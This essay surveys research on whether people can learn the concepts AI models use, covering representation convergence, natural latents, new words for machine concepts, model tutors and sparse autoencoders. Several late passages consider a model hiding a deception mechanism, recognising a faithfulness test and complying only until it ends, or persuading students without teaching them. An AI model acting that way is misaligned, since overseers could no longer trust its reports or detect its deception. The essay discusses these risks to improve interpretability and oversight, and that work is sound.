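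The "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science gives one reason to expect convergence. It holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this to neural networks, which also make accurate predictions about new cases. They conclude that successful networks probably represent real features of the world, and that better predictors are likely to capture its structure more closely. The argument gives more support to the claim that networks track something real than to the claim that they all track the same thing, since a street map and a sewer map of the same city can both be accurate.

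### Do networks agree on what is similar?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even with different training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

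Researchers can't simply compare two networks unit by unit, because the seventh unit in one has no particular connection to the seventh in the other. They can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in each model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

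score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of picture–caption pairs, and Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the neighbours of pair i in the vision model and the language model. If three of a picture's ten neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, that pair contributes 0.3.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten expected by chance with 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

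They also cite evidence that models trained only on text arranged colours so that the distances between them closely matched the differences people perceive.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to a general system. Larger networks can express more representations, so they are more likely to find the best one. Networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

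They support this with a proof about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so that either is enough to identify the event. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, such a network sets the similarity of observations a and b, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

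where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If two things appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. This depends only on how often the events occur together, so a network that saw only pictures and a network that read only sentences would learn the same similarities.

Real captions omit information, which Huh and colleagues expect to limit how closely models' representations can match. They doubt that language can fully describe watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality. The hypothesis therefore has little bearing on AlphaZero, which only plays board games. But AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without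 seeing human games, and its evaluations imply piece values close to those in beginners' books.

### Later tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Larger networks can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance when networks have more units per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by chance. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

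To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures. They then counted only the part of each score above the level that about 95 percent of the shuffled scores fell below. They tested 204 pairs of language and vision models with several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole arrangement of the inputs instead of just the nearest neighbours. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

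Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a collection of about a thousand captioned pictures, a vision model and a language model may choose the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because nothing else is at all similar. Given millions of pictures, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

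When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but it then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not agree more with vision models, although the earlier trend had predicted that they would.

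In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think these studies reach different conclusions partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures requires much finer agreement than finding them among 1,024. But as Koepke and colleagues had already pointed out, two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail, so they should also pass the stricter test. The high scores for models of the same type support this objection, because they show that passing the stricter test is at least partly possible.

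Shi and colleagues also question the correction that Gröger and colleagues used. In one family of language models, it reversed the trend in CKA with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its original direction. The correction may therefore have removed a real trend, and whether whole arrangements converge remains open.

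*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported convergence based on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by two models connected an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little to what researchers already knew from comparing neighbours.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so much of the similarity between models may come from their design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input and on hard problems where their reasoning failed, so similarity between models doesn't necessarily mean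 they reason in the same way.

Even a high score wouldn't show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models might agree because of spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs an account of what makes a representation refer to one thing rather than another. For example, two models might group photographs of cows together because of the grass in the background, and so agree on which images are neighbours without either having the concept of a cow.

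### Two observers and a biased coin

Agreement between networks is one kind of evidence for convergence. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have taken a mathematical approach, asking when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Their answer depends on what they call natural latents. A latent is a variable that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what they do see. If the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

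- **Mediation:** once we know L, the two parts are independent, so X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a factory makes two types of coin, one that lands heads 70 percent of the time and one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. Alice and Bob watch someone toss one of these coins 2,000 times. X₁ is the first thousand tosses and X₂ is the second. The type of coin meets the first condition, because anyone who knows it can learn nothing more about the second thousand tosses from the first. It also meets the second condition, because either thousand will almost certainly contain about 700 heads or about 300, which is enough to identify the type.

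Alice thinks of the coin as having a probability of heads, *p*. Bob, a gambler, thinks of it as his average winnings from a one-pound bet on heads at even odds, which are 2*p* − 1 pounds. Each can translate the other's concept exactly. Alice's 0.7 is an average gain of 40 pence for Bob, and her 0.3 is an average loss of 40 pence.

The theorem shows that this was no accident. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's, and suppose that A meets the redundancy condition and B meets the mediation condition. For any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But Alice can calculate A from either of them, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither of them varies. So A can't vary once B is fixed, and B therefore determines A. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that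 hold only approximately. The coin example needs this version because a thousand tosses have a tiny chance of being misleading.

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same data. This is a serious limitation for superhuman systems, which interest us because they predict some things better than we do. If AlphaZero expects White to win a position that a grandmaster considers equal, the theorem doesn't guarantee that either can translate the other's concepts.

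Many useful concepts also fail the redundancy condition. Whether an odd number of 40 lights are on is a simple concept, but we can't work it out from just the first 20 lights or just the last 20. A chess plan may depend on pieces on both sides of the board. People can learn some of these concepts easily, so failing the condition doesn't make a concept alien. A concept that meets the condition may still be hard to learn, because the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and the translation might be billions of bits long.

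### More accurate models that resemble us less

If more capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, then better networks should also resemble brains more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives this prediction from the Platonic hypothesis and proposes testing whether the factors that supposedly drive convergence, such as size, also make models more like brains.

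Early research on vision seemed to confirm the prediction. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. But in 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps primates recognise objects. The networks relied on different visual features from those these neurons respond to.

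Serre's group had found a similar pattern in 2022, when it compared the parts of a picture that 84 networks relied on with the parts that people used to recognise the same objects. The more accurate networks tended to be less like people. However, when the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts that mattered to people, the networks became both more humanlike and more accurate. So networks can become more accurate without becoming less humanlike, but ordinary training doesn't reliably achieve this.

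These studies are the clearest evidence that systems can become less like us as they improve. But they concern only one type of task, and a network can use unfamiliar clues to recognise a familiar object. For instance, it may tell dogs from cats by the texture of their fur, while a person looks at the shape of the head, but people could learn to use the texture too.

### When a missing concept makes the others inconsistent

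A machine concept can also change how familiar concepts relate to each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with someone who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by their distances from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to rise as the other falls. But suppose they could travel straight down from the equator, and we measured each distance along a sphere at their current depth. Each pole would be about 10,000 kilometres away at the surface, but only about 5,000 kilometres away halfway to the centre of the Earth. Both distances would fall, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

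Parisini and colleagues call depth a *frustrating* concept. In general, they compare two known concepts with a third direction in a network's activations, giving each pair a positive sign if they go together and a negative sign if they oppose each other. The three are frustrated if the product of the signs is negative. For example, someone who knows only positive and negative sentiment, which tend to oppose each other, might find sarcastic headlines hard to understand. A third concept, the intensity of sentiment, goes with both, so the signs are minus, plus and plus, and their product is negative.

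The researchers tested this on 28,000 news headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. For each task, they trained one model with two human concepts and another with those two and a third, frustrating concept. The original two concepts fit the underlying network's features better in the model that had the third. The researchers could detect this only by giving more weight to the directions that affected the answer. An ordinary geometric comparison showed no difference.

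The result is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping splits of the data, which are not independent tests. The missing concepts were ones that people already have, such as a solid wing pattern, and the researchers had deliberately left them out. The experiment therefore suggests a way to notice that a concept is missing, but doesn't show that networks have concepts people can't learn. If anything, the example of the Earth is encouraging, because a person who learned about depth would understand their old concepts better.

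### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that "more capable" describes a position on a single scale. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining performance across them into one score would be arbitrary. For example, a dolphin could design a test that every human would fail.

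Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it works like ours and strange if it doesn't. They see no reason to expect AI systems to pass through a humanlike stage on the way to being superhuman. Instead, they expect these systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They also distinguish outward familiarity, which concerns behaviour, from inward familiarity, which concerns the processes behind it. A system might stop making odd mistakes, and so become outwardly more familiar, but remain inwardly strange.

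Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers make these errors because they respond consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see. Critics often take the errors as proof that the classifier never understood the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to our susceptibility to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that people lack general intelligence.

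There is a good case that success or failure on a few tasks tells us little about how a system thinks, but this doesn't show that its concepts are beyond us. A pocket calculator also has a strange mix of strengths, yet people understand arithmetic. Patterns that people can't see aren't necessarily beyond their understanding either, because an instrument may be able to display them, as it can with ultraviolet light.

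### Agreement among machines

Adversarial images also show that machines can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool others, including networks with a different design or different training data, though people looking at the same images aren't fooled.

Models may form similar concepts for reasons that have little to do with reality. Many language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. People wrote most of that text, so the models' concepts may resemble ours through imitation, and the resemblance could weaken in systems that learn more from trial and error. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers also introduce bias because they often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of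 intelligence are possible.

An average score can also hide the concepts most relevant to this question. If a player and a chess program agreed completely on the neighbours of 99 percent of positions and not at all on the rest, their score would be 0.99, but concept 23 might matter only in the remaining 1 percent.

Comparing concepts is harder still when a system is beyond human level. Researchers can ask grandmasters which positions seem alike, but a grandmaster who lacks concept 23 will answer without using it. Any disagreement with the program would then show that the grandmaster lacks the concept, but not whether they could learn it. Researchers also can't safely extend the trends from weaker systems, because the research on vision shows that a trend towards resembling us can reverse.

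A better test would be to repeat the experiment by Schut and colleagues with increasingly strong versions of AlphaZero, teaching grandmasters the concepts new to each version. If the players learned a steadily smaller share of them from the same amount of teaching, that would suggest stronger programs form concepts that are harder for people to learn. If the share stayed the same, greater strength would not be making the concepts harder to learn, at least in chess.

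## If every machine concept can be learned, what does interpretability have to do?

Suppose grandmasters could learn every concept AlphaZero has, however strong it became. Researchers would still have to find the concepts, teach them, and check that the players had learned the right ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose explanatory optimism, which extends this supposition from chess to AI systems in general.

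### The strong and weak forms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the principle in two forms. According to the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, "everything" becomes "most", which could be measured as the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. Both forms assume that people have enough time, good explanations, and aids such as notes and software.

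Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form of this conjecture. They want minds in the same complexity class to be able to understand each other, much as one Turing machine can simulate another, but they leave it to others to define the class. The choice matters a great deal, because the strong form would be true by definition if the class contained only the machines that people can understand, and about as bold as Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers if it contained every possible machine.

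### Does interpretability depend on it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the causes and effects inside it, is intractable without the principle. They think the field needs at least the weak form. They find it unclear how the research could continue if researchers couldn't understand most of a model's concepts.

They are probably right about the ambition to understand a whole network, but many purposes require much less. To make a language model refuse fewer requests, a researcher needs to understand the direction that governs refusal, which is possible even if people could never grasp most of the model's other concepts. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether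 an AI diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. Even a partial insight can help a developer rule out one explanation of why a model fails.

Other purposes require more than the weak form. Suppose people understood 99 percent of what matters in a model's behaviour, and the other 1 percent included the mechanism it uses to deceive them. The weak form would be true, but nobody could safely vouch for the model's honesty. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Researchers who want to make that claim need the strong form to be true, or at least some assurance that they can learn any concept involved in deception.

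Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to accepting this themselves. They quote a maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and they say the right precision depends on whether someone wants a crude intervention or a guarantee. So the share of a model's concepts that people need to understand depends on their purpose.

The principle also doesn't guarantee that interpretability will succeed. It implies that explanations exist, but not that anyone will find them, and people might need more than a lifetime to understand them.

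### From explaining to teaching

If people can learn every machine concept, interpretability is largely a matter of teaching. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) says that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person receiving it, and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde thinks mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness. An exact formula for concept 23 would be faithful, but most grandmasters would learn nothing from it.

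Ayonrinde proposes two ways of using a model's own representations to teach people new concepts. As the names suggest, "pre-explanation learning" would teach people the concepts before they receive an explanation that uses them, while "mechanistic Socratic explanation" would work through questions and answers. In the first, a grandmaster might study 20 examples of concept 23 before hearing why AlphaZero made a certain move. In the second, the grandmaster might have to predict what the network would do if a pawn were missing, and then find out. Both proposals are about how to prepare the learner, and we can't tell from either how many concepts people could learn this way.

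### Inventing words that people and models share

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. A new word lets people refer to a concept briefly and combine it with other words, though it doesn't explain the concept. It can also prevent a false sense of familiarity. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded them that the network's concept might differ from theirs.

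A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. To add a word, the researchers create a new embedding and put the word in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They adjust only that embedding until the model's answers resemble a set of examples. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

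Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture in a new word what Gemma, a small Google model, rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. Someone could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, though the difference is modest.

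A larger study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. The score was the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that each word closed:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

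For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples of one concept averaged 1.2. The word for that concept cut the average to about 2 sentences, closing 98 percent of the gap. Across all seven concepts, the words closed 92 percent of the gap on average.

The researchers then gave Gemma a questionnaire about what its new words meant, although nobody had trained it to describe them. A second model summarised the answers. To check each summary, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The summaries closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 39 percent for the best single-word synonym in each case.

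These descriptions can change a model's behavior without telling people much. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens the models' answers but doesn't mean brevity to people.

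The results for wrong answers show another weakness of the test. The summary for that word closed 127 percent of the gap, so it produced more wrongness than the examples did. Its instructions were to reply with things like a random word or string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, but a person who read the summary might not learn what the original wrong answers were like.

Only one concept in the study resembles concept 23. Gemma learned a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a property people cannot easily see. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time with only a few examples in the prompt. None of these experiments tested whether people could learn a machine concept from a new word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the research, says that nobody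 yet knows when models can describe what they have learned.

### A model that adapts its lessons

Kim and colleagues want the model to act as a tutor. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model talks with a person, keeps track of what the person knows, and takes the initiative in helping them understand how the model works.

They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A chess model might infer from a player's answers that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then set puzzles just beyond the player's level, explain a new concept one step at a time, and answer questions. The grandmasters in the study by Schut and colleagues all had the same kind of lesson and couldn't ask AlphaZero anything.

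Kim and colleagues describe their examples as hypothetical, and the nearest experiments only partly test the idea. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports a study in which people practised on electrical circuits and then tried to use the same strategy in two related subjects. Some taught themselves, some had explanations from a system built on language models, and others had short explanations by experts. The system's explanations weren't good enough, but experts could already explain the strategy. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors read guidelines that language models had drawn from experts' unspoken know-how, then replied to students' mistakes. This knowledge was also human, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can teach people concepts of its own.

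Tutoring is also hard to evaluate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that what a person learns depends on how the conversation goes, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written report that others can check. They also suggest using language models in place of human learners in early tests, because human studies are slow and expensive. But a lesson that works on a model may not work on a person, as "lack" shows. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops interpretability tools for AI readers, also acknowledges that it is unclear how well tests on language models measure what people can understand.

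### How long would the lessons take?

Nobody knows how many unfamiliar concepts a large model uses, or how long people would need to learn them. But suppose a model has a million features that people have no concept for, and a person can learn each one in an hour. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so learning all the features would take 12.5 careers.

| Features to learn | Hours for each | Total hours | Time for one person |
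|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1.25 careers |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 careers |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 62.5 careers |

An hour may be too little, since learning the single skill of steering through four-dimensional mazes could take several. The table also assumes that people never forget a feature.

A team could share the work. If 500 people divided a million features equally and spent an hour on each, together they could learn them all in a year. But if they divided the features at random, the chance that one person had learned both features in any given pair would be only about 1 in 500, which would be a problem wherever two features work together. The team could reduce this problem by giving related features to the same person. Specialists could also explain their features to each other, as physicists do in large experiments,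 though they would then have to spend some of their time teaching.

Choosing the right concepts would save far more. If only one feature in a thousand mattered for some purpose, a single person could learn the 1,000 that mattered in six months. Researchers can find out whether a feature matters without understanding it, by removing it from the network and measuring how the behaviour changes. This works well for features that affect everyday behaviour, but less well for features that are active only in rare situations, which someone who wants a guarantee may care about most.

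New words might also save time, because people can combine the ones they know. Someone who had learned 1,000 words could form 499,500 pairs without more lessons, provided that each pair meant what its parts suggested. Hewitt and colleagues tested combinations on Gemma, using words for short answers, answers containing more numbers, and answers to which the Gemini model assigned a higher probability. The words combined, but not reliably. When the researchers asked for all three at once, 39 percent of the answers were short, 47 percent had more numbers and 67 percent were more probable.

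Hewitt and colleagues doubt that even an exhaustive map of a model's features would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it properly. Each new model would also require more work. If 90 percent of the features carried over from the old one, the remaining 100,000 would take another 1.25 careers.

### Can people trust the teacher?

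What a model teaches people about itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues say that models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. When people ask a language model to explain a decision, its answer is often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the decision, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The paper proposes training models to describe their computations faithfully.

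Even an accurate teacher has to simplify, and one that knows what a student finds convincing can choose a simplification that satisfies the student without helping them understand. If developers reward a model when students say they understand, they may be training it to persuade. It would be safer to reward it when students correctly predict the model's behaviour in new cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test of this kind. A model answers a question, for instance about whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A separate model reads the explanation and predicts how the first model would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, and they contained information that an outside observer didn't have. But the readers were models, which may pick up hints that people miss. *Do LLM Self-Explanations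 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether explanations improve the predictions of human users as well as AI judges.

A test like this is fair only if someone other than the teacher chooses the new cases. Even then, it can miss rare behaviour. If a model departs from its explanation in one case in 10,000, a test on 200 random cases has only a 2 percent chance of including a departure. Researchers would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance. A deceptive model might also detect the test and follow its explanation until the test was over.

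Researchers can also check a model's explanation of its own output by intervening on the model. If the explanation attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's blood pressure, they can change the blood pressure in the record, or alter the feature inside the network that represents it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong. If it changes, blood pressure did matter, but the explanation may have left out something that mattered more.

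Kim and colleagues imagine combining these checks with conversation. Researchers would alter parts of a model while it explained what was happening to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could observe directly. The idea is promising, but nobody knows how often it would catch a lie. For high-stakes safety work, Kim and colleagues prefer methods that inspect the network without relying on its cooperation.

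Another option is to have an AI assistant do the teaching. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an assistant on tasks that require knowledge of another network's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do. Its developers could check those predictions against the network millions of times. They would then have to put the assistant's knowledge into a form people can use, so someone would still have to check that people had learned the right thing.

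### Who ends up with the knowledge?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope people will use interpretability to learn what machines discover. They write, "Any Machine Knowledge can become Human Knowledge." They think this could lead to an explosion in human understanding and make interpretability one of the most important projects in modern science.

They call the opposite outcome epistemic disempowerment, in which people live in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. They expect this to happen by default once machines do most of the advanced work. No scientist today understands all of science, but each field has people who understand its latest results. In the future they describe, that might not be true of any field.

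Even if explanatory optimism is right and people can learn any machine concept, they may never learn them all. At an hour per concept, a full-time student could learn 2,000 concepts a year. If machines added 10,000 a year to one field, it would take five students to keep up, and each would know only a fifth of the new concepts. Someone would also have to pay the students to learn concepts that machines could already use.

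## If some machine concepts cannot be learned, what can interpretability still do?

Suppose explanatory optimism is false, and a language model that reviews software for security flaws uses a concept no human can form. Researchers have found that feature 8112 represents the concept and often determines whether the model approves a program, but years of teaching haven't helped anyone grasp the concept. The researchers could still find out a good deal about it.

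### What could researchers know about feature 8112?

Researchers can refer to the concept by its number, much as McGinn refers to P. They can also locate it, for instance as a direction in the activations of the model's twentieth layer, but they would first have to make sure the feature belongs to the model.

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding together a few directions from a long list, known as a dictionary. Training it again from different random starting values produces a different dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the features that seem most important can be the least likely to reappear. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared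 with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The activations varied enormously along a single direction, and each dictionary split that direction up differently. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features reappeared in the affected models. So the tool used to find a feature may be the only reason it looks important and no one can understand it.

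If 8112 passes this test, the researchers can record which programs activate it most strongly, but they may see a pattern that isn't there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2021 experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues with the language model BERT. People looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit and found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, but in only 14 percent of the sets of sentences picked at random. One unit received three confident but contradictory descriptions because the experimenters had drawn the sentences from three different collections of text.

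The researchers can also intervene, for example by removing feature 8112 to see which verdicts change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the model by copying in activations from an input that has the property. Removing 8112 shows whether the model uses the feature. The other two tests require someone to know which programs have the property, and nobody can tell except by reading the feature itself, so the researchers couldn't tell when 8112 was wrong.

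Finally, they can relate 8112 to concepts they already have. It might be active in 70 percent of programs with memory errors and in only 2 percent of the rest, which would make it a useful warning sign.

Mainly, they would not know how 8112 will behave on new kinds of input. They can calculate its value for any program they have, but they can't work out in advance what sort of program will activate it. A record of no harm in 10,000 programs would be little evidence about programs in a language invented next year. Physicists can use the concept of an electron to predict what electrons will do in a device nobody has built, but the researchers have no such understanding of 8112.

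### Approximating the concept

The researchers could settle for a familiar concept that comes close. Suppose the rule "has a memory error or stores passwords carelessly" agrees with 8112 on 950 of 1,000 test programs. The rule may be a fair summary if the other 50 are ordinary programs with nothing in common. But if attackers wrote most of those 50 to get past the reviewer, the rule fails on the programs for which people need it most.

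To measure how well a dictionary of features approximates a whole layer of a network, researchers usually rebuild the layer's activations from the features, subtract the result from the real activations, and calculate the share of the variance that is left over. Even when that share is small, the leftover part can account for much of the layer's effect on the network's output.

In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic split a model's internal representations of various concepts into two parts. One part, which typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, used only directions closely tied to the words the model was likely to produce. When the researchers replaced this part with the matching part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they replaced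 the rest, this happened in 5 percent. An approximation could therefore capture more than 90 percent of a representation's variance and still miss most of its effect on the model's answers.

### How much do current dictionaries leave unexplained?

Researchers have measured the unexplained remainder in at least three ways:

| What they measured | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations, leaving out the dominant direction | Several open models | 12 to 33% |
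| Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | An 18-layer language model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

The first row comes from Delisle and Tan, who also showed that the usual figure, the share of variance explained, can be misleading. Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, explained 99.96 percent of the variance. But almost 99.9 percent of the variance lay along one direction that is easy to reproduce, and the dictionary missed 33 percent of the variance in all the other directions.

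The second row comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced a method of replacing parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret. Since the replacements are imperfect, the method adds error terms to make up the difference, then traces how information flows from the words of a prompt to the model's answer. The 39 percent is the share of this flow that passes through at least one error term. The third row is the judgement of researchers who applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and felt they had gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The three percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which model is harder to understand.

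The concepts a dictionary misses aren't necessarily alien, as a chess experiment in Shi and colleagues' survey shows. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games and tested whether dictionaries could recover facts about the board, such as which piece stood on a given square. The best dictionary scored 0.48 out of 1. Linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on examples with known answers, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The dictionary missed much of the information the model had about the board, even though a beginner could understand it.

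Dictionaries can miss features even when all of them are ordinary. Anton Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained dictionaries with room for exactly that many. In one setting, two types of dictionary explained about two thirds of the variance but correctly identified only three of the features. A dictionary can therefore explain much of the variance without finding the right features, and even a large unexplained remainder can consist of ordinary features.

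The remainder has several technical causes. Dictionaries learn rare features poorly, and some training methods make them underestimate how active a feature is. They also represent each feature as a single direction, but some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes that much of the remainder is ordinary features the dictionaries haven't learned yet. Better tools have already reduced it. Delisle and Tan cut the 33 percent for Qwen by about a third by treating the dominant direction separately, and the method in *Circuit Tracing* raised the explained share of the flow from 37 to 61 percent without a larger dictionary.

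None of this shows that the remainder is free of alien concepts. The explained part may contain them too, because a dictionary can list feature 8112 and reproduce its activity perfectly even if nobody understands it. Somebody has to try teaching people a concept to find out whether they can learn it.

### Convincing without explaining

People can have excellent reasons to believe something they don't understand. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would justify believing the hypothesis even if no one could follow the proof. In an interactive proof, a person questions a machine that may give false answers, and can become nearly certain that a claim is true without learning why.

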